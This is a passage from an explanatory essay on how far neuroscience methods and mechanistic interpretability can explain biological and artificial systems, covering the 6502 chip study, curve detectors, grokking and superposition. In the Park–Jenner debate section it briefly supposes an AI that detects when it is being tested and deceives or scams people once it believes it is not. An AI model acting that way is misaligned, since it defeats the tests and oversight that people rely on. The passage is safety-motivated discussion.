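The third row shows that a working i gene can control a z gene on another piece of DNA, so its product must spread through the cell. The last two rows show that an operator controls only the z gene beside it. In 1961 Jacob and Monod combined these results into a model in which the repressor binds to the operator and blocks a group of neighbouring genes, which they named an operon. When lactose enters the cell, the repressor detaches from the operator.

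Jacob and Monod had described the algorithm without knowing what the repressor was, and thought it was probably RNA. Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it in 1966 and found that it was a protein. A normal cell contains only about ten copies, so they used a mutant whose repressor binds more tightly to a lactose-like chemical, and tracked the repressor with a radioactive form of that chemical. Biologists did not publish the structure of the whole repressor bound to DNA until 1996. By then they had also found a second control, an activator protein that increases the operon's activity only when glucose is scarce.

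The model also did not predict what an individual cell would do. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner had already found that a moderate dose of a lactose-like chemical turns the operon fully on in some cells and leaves it off in others. One of the operon's genes makes a protein that lets more of the chemical in, so a cell that starts to switch on tends to stay on. It took until 2008 for researchers to trace the start of this process to a chance event, in which the repressor comes completely off the DNA long enough for the cell to make a burst of that protein.

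### What made these cases fast

Both problems had a small set of possible answers and an experiment whose result was easy to read. Researchers studied them in bacteria that can divide in under an hour, and could use mutants to isolate one part of the mechanism. Many other organisms share the mechanisms, at least in part. The table compares both problems with two slower cases on these traits.

| Trait | Genetic code | Lac operon | Unexplained *E. coli* genes | Motion direction in the retina |
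|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, discrete answer | 64 words | a few parts, working or broken | about 1,600 separate problems | for the algorithm, but not for the circuit |
| Decisive assay | virus growth, radioactivity | enzyme or no enzyme | often lacking | for the algorithm, but not for the circuit |
| Rapid growth | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mutants that isolate a part | yes | yes | yes, but many look normal | only from 2001 |
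| Shared mechanism | nearly all life | many bacteria | often | partly |

Quick success seems to depend most on a small answer and a decisive assay. Fast-growing bacteria and plentiful mutants made the assays for the code and the operon much easier, but they were clearly not enough, since researchers have both for the unexplained genes of *E. coli*. They were not always necessary either, since Barlow and Levick had neither when they worked out the retina's main algorithm within two years. Barlow and Levick had a few candidate computations and stimuli that could distinguish between them. The worm's touch reflex, another early success, involved a few types of neuron and an outcome that anyone could see.

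The speed of the experiments also depended on laboratory technique. Nirenberg recalls that freezing prepared extracts and replacing a slow washing step with filters let his group do in one day work that had taken eight to ten days.

A shared mechanism helped because evidence from one organism applied to another. Crick and colleagues used results from a tobacco virus and human haemoglobin to argue that the code's words do not overlap. In 1968 Crick wrote that the code table, worked out mainly in *E. coli*, must be very similar in tobacco plants and humans. Findings about the lac operon applied less completely to other organisms. Proteins that switch genes on and off are common, but human genes often have several distant control elements.

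### Near misses and earlier starts

These traits come from two cases that people remember because they succeeded. A decisive assay is also easier to recognise afterwards. When Nirenberg described his plan to a colleague, the colleague called it "suicidal". Nirenberg recounts that researchers in two other laboratories tried nearly the same experiment as he and Matthaei did, but with artificial RNA that contained only adenine. One, in Ochoa's laboratory, spent a year on it, and the other worked in Watson's laboratory. Both failed because the acid they used to collect the protein did not collect polylysine, the product of that RNA.

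How quick the work looks also depends on the starting date. The table was complete five years after the poly-U experiment, seven years after Nirenberg began building his extract in 1959, 13 years after the double helix, and 22 years after Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported in 1944 that genes consist of DNA. In his Nobel lecture, Nirenberg credited Avery's discovery, earlier work linking genes to enzymes, and the enzyme that made artificial RNA possible. Magasanik (1999), in *A Midcentury Watershed*, likewise traces molecular biology to a few 1940s discoveries about microbes.

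Jacob and Monod had a model of the lac operon only about two years after the mating experiment. But Monod had been studying how bacteria switch from one sugar to another since about 1940, so describing the algorithm took about 20 years in all. That is about ten times as long as Barlow and his colleagues took for the rabbit's retina after they first reported its direction-selective cells.

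## What happened when neuroscience's methods were tried on a microprocessor?

Jacob and Monod could explain the lac operon because it has only a few parts, each of which either works or doesn't. Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought his colleagues had no good way to study anything much more complicated. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet he worried that they understood it less as they collected more facts. His mathematics teacher had advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio.

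The radio has about a hundred components. The biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire connects a long metal rod to the rest of the radio, so the biologists call the rod the "Most Important Component". Another researcher finds that some radios need a graphite object instead, and a third discovers a switch that determines which of the two matters. An engineer would probably recognise two antennas for different wavebands. The biologists end up with a list of all the parts and connections, and they know what happens when they remove each part.

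With this list they can replace a part that has visibly burned out. They can't fix a radio whose adjustable parts are set wrongly, because they can't tell a part's setting from its appearance or connections. Lazebnik blamed biology's lack of a formal language. An engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the value of each component, so any engineer can calculate what the circuit will do and spot familiar units such as amplifiers. A biologist's diagram joins proteins with arrows and is usually useless for calculation. But the essay doesn't separate the engineer's language from their knowledge of how people design radios, which lets a repairman know there is an amplifier inside before opening the box.

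### A chip as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real version of this test on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple I and, in nearly identical form, Atari's games console. A team of enthusiasts had already dissolved the packaging of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A simulator based on this tracing calculates the state of every transistor and wire accurately enough to run the original games.

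Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing. They could record everything, alter any transistor and repeat any experiment exactly.

They also already knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. These parts include registers, which each hold one small number, and an arithmetic unit, which does calculations such as addition. The chip may then store the result in memory before it fetches the next instruction. Computer science undergraduates learn this account, and Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead a researcher to it.

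### Wiring and lesions

To analyze the wiring, they used an algorithm they had developed to sort the cells in a connectome into types by their connections. They applied it to the region around three of the registers. One type consisted of transistors that hold a value between clock ticks. Two others mostly worked as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and a fourth controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groupings are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of groups doesn't explain how the chip decodes an instruction.

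Next, Jonas and Kording lesioned the transistors one at a time. They did this by forcing a transistor permanently on, then checking whether the chip still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors the lesion made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 lesions stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

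Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use, though a researcher who didn't know how the chip works might call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that forcing one transistor on holds the adder's carry into the 8s column at 1. In binary, 6 + 3 is 0110 + 0011. The carry into that column is 1 anyway, so the damaged chip still gets 9. But 3 + 4 is 0011 + 0100, where the carry should be 0, and the chip gets 15 instead of 7.

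*Donkey Kong* alone fails if it is the only game that needs a sum of the second kind before its first frame. The transistor would matter just as much to any other program that needs such a sum, and *Donkey Kong* might still have run if its programmers had arranged their data differently. The lesions that stopped every game are not much easier to interpret, because a game that never starts looks the same whether the chip has failed to decode instructions or failed to add.

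### Tuning curves, correlations and rhythms

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how strongly it responds to different values of something such as brightness. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, none of which has a direct role in setting the brightness. Their tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game, which change both the chip's activity and the picture.

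"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" analyzed correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, yet a model that assumed the transistors switched independently badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in groups of neurons, and often hope it will help them learn how neurons interact. The chip produces this pattern through very simple interactions, so finding it in a brain reveals little about how the brain computes.

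They also averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors, much as brain scanners and some electrodes average the activity of many neurons. The averages resembled brain recordings, with different rhythms in different regions and a similar spread of power across fast and slow frequencies. Some neuroscientists take such a spread as a sign that the brain keeps itself near a tipping point between two kinds of activity. That explanation is hard to believe for the 6502, whose rhythms are by-products of its computation.

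### Inferring influence from recordings

Granger causality is a way to infer which of two signals influences the other. A researcher predicts signal Y from its own past, then checks whether adding the past of signal X improves the prediction:

Y(t) = Σₖ aₖ·Y(t − k) + error

Y(t) = Σₖ aₖ·Y(t − k) + Σₖ bₖ·X(t − k) + error

X "Granger-causes" Y if the second equation predicts Y clearly better. But X can improve the prediction without affecting Y, for example when a third signal drives both and reaches X first. Jonas and Kording used a version that reduces this problem by accounting for the other recorded signals, and applied it to the averages from five regions of the chip.

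Some of the results were right. The analysis found that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register where the chip does most of its arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong* it also reported an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. A researcher without the chip's design could not have told the true findings from the false ones.

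Jonas and Kording's last analysis, dimensionality reduction, was the only one to use all the transistors at once. This method describes the activity of many units as a mixture of a few underlying signals. They arranged the activity in a table X, with one row per transistor and one column per moment, and looked for two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative entries, such that X ≈ W·H. The rows of H are the underlying signals, and W gives how much each signal contributes to each transistor's activity.

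Of the six signals for *Space Invaders*, two closely followed the chip's clock and one followed the line that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write line are important, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they compared the six signals with 25 that they already knew. They had also chosen six by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Since almost everything the chip does involves its clock, finding the clock explains very little about any particular computation.

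By the end, the researchers had a complete parts list and knew the effect of lesioning each transistor. Their simulator also predicted the chip's behaviour, but only by copying it transistor by transistor. Programmers have written much faster emulators of the 6502 that carry out its instructions directly instead of simulating its transistors, but they had to know the instructions first. None of the seven analyses recovered the instructions, or the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing them.

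### Was it a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop before publication, some neuroscientists loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains evolved, vary and have backup circuits, whereas a small team designed the 6502 to respond the same way every time. But variability and backup circuits should make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they don't explain why the methods failed on the chip.

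Sejnowski's other, more serious objection is that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, but in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections. The differences between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* are in the games' programs, so a researcher who lesions only the chip cannot find them. In a trained neural network, as in a brain, what the system has learned is in the connections. A part that matters for only one task is therefore more likely to be specialised for that task, although a lesion alone doesn't prove it.

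*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an online essay by a neuroscientist, develops this argument. Engineers keep the levels of a computer independent so that people who write games needn't think about transistors. Training instead adjusts all of a network's weights to improve its overall performance, which may be why single units often track something recognisable in the input. The essay's examples are interpretable units in artificial networks and neurons in the human brain that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston. They are a good reason not to assume that the methods will fail on neural networks because they failed on the chip. But they are also cases where the methods worked, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has a thorough mechanistic account of either brains or language models.

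The three games were a poor set of behaviours, as Jonas and Kording partly admit. They simulated little more than the start of each game, and write that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The chip could have been programmed to do only addition, and the damaged carry in the earlier example would then have shown up as wrong sums. They kept to games because neuroscientists can rarely make an animal use just one kind of computation. Interpretability researchers have far more control over a network's inputs, so this part of the result applies less to them.

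Jonas and Kording did not try every method that neuroscientists had (Medical Xpress, 2017). Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean that a whole field must fail after working for decades with its own tools and theories. He agreed with Jonas and Kording that more data would not be enough, and compared neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers had catalogued the planets' motions but had no theory of gravity.

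Engineers do reverse-engineer chips, but they rely heavily on knowing how other engineers design them. When a team traced the 6502 from photographs, the images didn't capture the layer that would have shown another 1,018 transistors, so the team inferred them from the surrounding circuits. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. Eight engineers had produced the 6502 within about a year, according to Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor*, which limited how much unfamiliar machinery it could contain. An article in HackSpace suggests that neurobiologists could borrow techniques from people who reverse-engineer hardware. That seems worth trying, but nobody laid out a brain or a trained network according to conventions that a researcher can look up.

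People have also used the chip study to argue that interpretability is taking the wrong approach. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, notes that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 50 million times as many as the chip has transistors, and argues that methods which fail on the simpler system cannot work on the larger one. Seol describes current methods, including activation patching, as ways of drawing "correlation maps". That is wrong about activation patching, which is an intervention in which researchers replace an activation and observe the effect, as with the recordings of rain and a vacuum cleaner. Its weaknesses are therefore closer to those of the lesions than to those of the tuning curves.

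### A second attempt on the chip

Kording later returned to the 6502 with a narrower question. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) asked whether a program could learn from examples to tell which transistors affect which others. To get the correct answers, they changed the state of one transistor at a time in the simulator and recorded which others changed within half a clock tick.

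The effects were sparse and changed over time. In the first stretch of *Donkey Kong*, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link. Changing one transistor affected a large part of the chip at one moment and hardly anything at two earlier moments. Changing another had no effect on any other transistor at the time tested, even though it was wired to others, much like the silent synapses in the worm.

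Wang and Kording trained a neural network on recordings of pairs from one half of the chip and tested it on pairs from the other half. They scored it by average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all the causal pairs above all the others. When links are this rare, more familiar scores can make a method look better than it is. For example, if a method detects 90 per cent of 300 real links and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 35,700 pairs, it flags 270 real links and 3,570 false ones, so only 7 per cent of the links it flags are real.

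On *Donkey Kong* the trained network averaged 0.48, compared with 0.13 for both Granger causality and simple correlation. It scored 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*, although it had not trained on either game. This is a large improvement, but the network had to learn from thousands of known links in the same chip, and neuroscientists rarely have anything comparable for a brain. Wang and Kording also set out to find only which transistors affect which, so even a perfect score would have left the chip's algorithm to be worked out.

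### Testing methods on networks with known algorithms

Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on systems with known workings before trusting them on brains. Interpretability researchers can build such systems themselves. Olah and his colleagues did so with toy networks whose features they chose in advance. Tracr, a compiler, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. InterpBench is a collection of networks that researchers trained to carry out known algorithms using known components.

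With such a network, researchers can check a method's answer against the known circuit. Suppose 10 of the network's 100 components carry out the algorithm, and a method names 12 components, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 8/12, or 67 per cent, and it has found 8/10, or 80 per cent, of the circuit. Without the known answer, the researchers could only have checked whether the 12 components seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour.

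A good score on this test would show that the method can find where a computation happens. It would take a separate test to show whether a person could then work out what the computation is, which Jonas and Kording could not do for the chip. Like the chip, compiled networks follow steps that a person planned, so they are probably tidier than networks that learn freely. A network trained to follow a known algorithm may be closer to an ordinary one, but the researcher still chooses the structure in advance. Success on these networks therefore doesn't show that a method will work on a large language model, though a method that fails on them is unlikely to do better there.

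*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* uses a network whose connections came from simulated evolution rather than a planned layout. The study lesions several elements at a time, which helps when one part can replace another. Single lesions would give both parts a score of zero, as with the two genes that each make enough of an enzyme. If the researcher removes both parts and adds them back one at a time, the first restores the task and the second adds nothing. Each part therefore scores one half when averaged over the two orders. This measures each part's contribution more fairly, but it doesn't identify what either part does.

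### From a part that matters to what it does

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on past mistakes in neuroscience and interpretability to set out the steps a researcher must take between finding something inside a network and claiming to know the mechanism. They don't test whether researchers who follow these steps reach correct explanations more often, though this could be tested on networks with known algorithms.

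Every result depends partly on how the researcher measured it. The result of activation patching, for instance, can change with the replacement activation the researcher chooses and how they score the output. Researchers should also treat their choice of unit as a guess. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still read out information about a task after excluding the individual neurons that were selective for it. On the 6502, a single transistor is usually too small to have a meaningful role, so a register or an adder is a better choice of unit.

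Hu and colleagues distinguish information that is present in a system from information the system uses. Experimenters can tell what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Similarly, the fact that some transistors are tuned to brightness doesn't show that the chip uses that information. Researchers can test whether information is used by removing or changing it and checking whether later stages change as expected.

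An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts song at once by disturbing circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Neural networks can also compensate for a missing part, so the measured effect of removing it depends on how the rest of the system reacts.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation the part is supposed to perform, then predicting what an intervention should and shouldn't change. This can reveal much more than seeing that a game fails to start and calling the part a "Donkey Kong transistor", which yields no such predictions. In the chip's damaged adder, for example, if the transistor controls the carry into the column worth 8, forcing it on should leave a sum correct when the carry was due anyway and make it too large by exactly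 8 when it wasn't (allowing for the limited size of the chip's numbers). Instructions that don't use the adder should work normally.

Even after researchers know what several parts do, they still have to find out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experimenters could not have shown by silencing only one side.

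The final step is to check which parts of the explanation still hold in other conditions or in another version of the system. Hu and colleagues cite language models in which the algorithm for a task stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that implemented it changed. Engineers can also build an adder in several ways, so an explanation in terms of carrying digits could apply to many chips, unlike a list of the 6502's important transistors.

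## How much does full access to a network's weights help?

Jonas and Kording could record and alter every transistor in the 6502 but still did not recover its instructions. Interpretability researchers have the same kind of access to a neural network. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why he finds his job easier than a neuroscientist's and lists six advantages. The essay mentions neuroscience's obstacles only in general terms, but the worm and the retina provide an example of each.

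| What a researcher can do with a network | What held up work on the worm or the retina |
|---|---|
| Record every neuron's response to any number of inputs | Randi and colleagues could stimulate one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm |
| Read the sign and strength of every connection | The worm's wiring diagram doesn't show which connections excite and which inhibit |
| Study one neuron in place of thousands of identical copies | Each starburst cell has its own connections, which people had to trace |
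| Compute an input that strongly excites a neuron | Barlow and Levick did not know where to put their spots of light |
| Silence or change any part exactly | Nobody removed starburst cells selectively until 2001 |
| Return to the same specimen and share it | Electron microscopists sliced up the retina whose cells they had recorded |

### How the advantages work

Knowing a network's weights helps less if nobody knows what its neurons do. A weight of 0.8 between two neurons means little until a researcher has found out what each responds to. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore divided reverse engineering into two steps, understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights between them, and called neither step easy.

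Repeated weights make the first step much shorter in image networks. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same detector at every position in the image. If a layer has 112 × 112 positions, 12,544 neurons share one set of weights, and a researcher has to study only one of them. Olah estimated that InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons in its early layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. The whole network has about 10,000 distinct neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the curve studies. That is few enough for a group to go through one by one.

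Networks also learn near-copies that nobody designed, such as curve detectors for different orientations. According to *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), exploiting this symmetry can simplify some early circuits by as much as 50 times. Biologists can simplify their models similarly by assuming that all cells of one type behave alike, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for the fly, but they have to check that assumption against the animal.

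To compute an input that excites a neuron, a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where x is the image and η is the size of each step. If a whole dog's head appears, the neuron probably responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur. The result depends partly on the limits the researcher sets on the image, for example to keep it smooth. It also shows only what excites the neuron most.

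*Curve Detectors* describes a neuron that seemed to prefer upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. The computed and drawn images were useful, but someone still had to look at photographs and recognise what they had in common.

Exact edits let researchers test such interpretations. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes a network that generates pictures. Silencing 20 of its units removed more than half of the tree pixels. Activating "door" units added doors to a picture, but only where a door made sense and never in the sky, so other parts of the network must also affect whether it draws a door.

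Olah also valued having researchers study the same network. His collaborators all knew that neuron 447 in one layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. When a colleague at another institution posted work on Twitter that used the network, Olah could recognise by eye which neurons the colleague had used. Researchers who share a network can start from the neurons that others have already explained.

### Gradients, training records and small networks

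Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, added gradients to the list in a comment on *The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay by Peter Park. Gradients measure how much an output would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. A computer can calculate them for every part of a network in one backward pass, whereas Randi and colleagues had to stimulate the worm's neurons one at a time to measure something similar.

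A gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, x − 1) and its input x is 0.5. The gradient is zero because a slight change in x leaves the output at zero, but raising x by 1 would raise the output to 0.5. A researcher who relied on the gradient alone would wrongly conclude that the input doesn't matter.

Jenner also noted that researchers can watch a network change throughout training and train small networks on simple tasks to create easier versions of a problem. Another commenter, Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, added that researchers know the exact learning algorithm and training data. Nobody has a comparable record of how a worm's nervous system evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

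### Alien machines and 1960s electrodes

Pope's 2021 post begins with researchers who have hardly any of these advantages. An alien gives them a collection of AI agents, some about as clever as a rat and others as clever as a person. The agents run on something like neural networks, and the researchers have a few decades to study them with 1960s technology.

Each agent is unique, its training data are gone, and nobody can copy it, pause it or run it again on a different input. To see inside, the researchers must push electrodes into the hardware. They can use at most ten per agent, and each attempt may break something. The electrodes are much larger than the circuits, so they can measure or alter only the average activity of the surrounding area.

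Pope asks readers to guess whether the researchers would find places that correspond to the agents' reward signal and where an electric current is itself rewarding. These places would have to be in much the same position in each agent. Anyone judging by progress on artificial networks would probably say no. But James Olds and Peter Milner discovered such places in rats' brains in 1953, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963. Brain stimulation has since proved rewarding in every vertebrate tested. Pope concludes that brains must be much more interpretable than current networks.

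One reader objected that these findings are coarse. The reward sites nearly match what people mean by "reward", but the mismatch could be disastrous if someone used a similar finding to decide whether to trust a very capable AI. Pope replied that he was citing the old methods' success as evidence that interpretable designs exist, not proposing to apply those methods to new systems.

The objection still limits what the example can show. Olds and Milner could deliberately change an animal's behaviour by stimulating a site in its brain, but this did not show how the brain calculates reward or what a particular rat wanted. They had an unusually clear test, since an animal that finds the stimulation rewarding will work to get more of it. Pope chose the example knowing that it had succeeded, and he acknowledged that selective reporting probably makes brain research look better than it is.

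The example also weakens the case for access. If researchers found the reward sites with a few crude electrodes, perfect recordings would not have saved them much time on that problem. Full access should matter more for questions that researchers cannot answer with crude electrodes, such as how a circuit combines its inputs.

### Is there a shortcut to find?

Park, who has researched complex biological and social systems, thought access would produce only a "moderate increase" in speed over neuroscience. His argument is based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out is to run it.

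A process is reducible if we can predict a later state without simulating every step before it. For a quantity that doubles at every step, x(t) = 2ᵗ · x(0) gives step 1,000 directly, and astronomers can likewise predict the Earth's position far ahead. Park argued that ecosystems are not reducible, because their parts interact in too many ways and keep producing new situations. He expected the same of a highly capable AI acting in the world. If so, reading its weights would be no quicker a way to predict its behavior than running it in the environment where people intend to use it.

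Park accepted that simple models can make reliable predictions about such systems, but only limited ones. For example, biologists can explain why most species that reproduce sexually have about as many males as females, but few of their predictions are that precise.

Jenner agreed that nobody could predict a very capable AI's behavior in detail without running it, but he thought some coarse facts might be easy to extract. Someone who roughly understands AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing program, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

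He also imagined researchers finding a computation that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test environment. When they change its result, the AI starts trying to scam the simulated people around it. Jenner called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but said that Park's argument did not rule it out.

Park answered that researchers would need to be extremely lucky to find such facts quickly, and that it would be more efficient to run AI systems in secure isolation. Jenner replied that a test may not reveal deception unless the AI has a real opportunity to deceive, or believes it has one. Another commenter challenged Jenner's side by suggesting that some harm might arise from an AI's interactions with the world and leave no recognisable sign inside it.

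Jenner's reply succeeds against the strongest version of Park's claim, because a system can be unpredictable in detail and still have simple properties. Park also relied on an analogy with ecosystems and did not show that trained networks are irreducible. Another reader pointed out that some systems are more predictable than others, and that interpretability could turn out to be more like chemistry, where simplified models work well, than like ecology. These arguments don't show that the facts needed for safety are easy to find. The cases researchers have already worked through are better evidence of how much work it takes to find them.

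### Curve detectors, eight years on

Researchers have kept revising the list of InceptionV1's curve detectors since Olah's team explained them in January 2021. The team had noticed gaps between the orientations the neurons covered, and thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations, helped fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found features that fill several of the gaps.

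The study's sparse autoencoder also split one double-curve neuron into three main features. Two of them detected single curves, and the third still detected both. When the researcher trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, so the third may have been an artifact of the method.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats both the neurons and the autoencoder's features as fragments of one structure. As a curve turns through a full circle, the layer's activations trace a closed loop, and each neuron or feature covers only part of it. A method that groups several directions into one block captured the whole loop. Researchers had all the weights throughout, but eight years after Olah noticed the family, they were still working out how best to divide it into parts.

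### A network that adds by rotating

The explanation of modular addition came faster and was more complete. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7 when the clock has 113 positions. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks learning tasks of this kind show a pattern called grokking, in which they first memorise their examples and much later suddenly begin to get new ones right.

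About a year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered those pairs perfectly, and after around 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right too.

The network turns each number into angles and adds the angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by their sines and cosines and combines them using school trigonometry:

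cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The network uses a similar identity for the sine. For every possible answer c, it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.

One frequency doesn't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while the answer off by 8 scores 0.998 − 0.990 + 0.819 + 0.986 − 0.418, or about 1.4.

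The evidence for this account is unusually strong. A formula using only these five frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When the team removed the five, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Replacing the network's output with the formula also reduced the average error on unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues then used the training record to explain the sudden improvement. The rotation mechanism had grown gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The network's answers to new problems became accurate only after the mechanism was in place, as training removed the memorised answers.

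This case had nearly every advantage on the extended list, including a small network trained for study, a small, exact task, and well-known mathematics that fitted the task. The explanation does not necessarily apply to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sum.

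### The wrong mathematics for multiplication

For more than three years after the explanation of modular addition, researchers lacked a clear account of how networks do modular multiplication, even though the task looks similar and they had equally good access to the networks. When they broke the networks' activity into frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition, they found nearly all frequencies present and concluded that multiplication used a different and less interpretable algorithm.

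*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced the confusion to the choice of frequencies, which suited addition but not multiplication. If the clock has a prime number of positions, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number. With 7 positions, for example, the powers of 3 are:

3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, 3⁶ = 1.

For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ modulo 7, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵ = 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The network had reduced multiplication to addition in this way. When the researchers analysed it in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the neurons fell into clear groups.

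The researchers had every weight and could run any experiment, so missing data cannot explain the delay. They were describing the network in terms that hid its simplicity. Neuroscientists may face a similar problem. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that a decade of major advances in recording brain activity has not produced a theory of how neural computation leads to intelligent behaviour.

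### Circuits in language models

Researchers have explained particular behaviours of language models less completely. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Those 26 heads reproduced about 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name when the researchers held the other heads' contributions at their averages.

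In March 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was then selling. These graphs trace how features inside a model contribute to a particular answer. Its researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases showed only part of the mechanism.

These percentages measure different things, so 95 per cent for addition is not necessarily better than 87 per cent for names. But the explanations clearly differ in scope. Nanda and colleagues explained everything their network does, Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour of a small language model, and Anthropic explained individual answers from a much larger one. Anthropic could attempt this because it had the model's weights, whereas outside researchers have no access to the weights of closed models.

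## What makes neural networks harder to study than organisms?

Full access to a network's weights doesn't give researchers a list of the parts that explain what it does. Biologists can see where one of the worm's neurons ends and the next begins, and each gene is a stretch of DNA that they can sequence or delete. A network's neurons are just as easy to identify, but because of superposition they are often the wrong units for explaining its behavior.

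### Storing three features in two numbers

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained the toy networks that Olah described. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When most of the features were present at once, a network given five features and room for two numbers stored only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 per cent it stored all five.

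The simplest case has three equally important features and two numbers. The best arrangement gives each feature a direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

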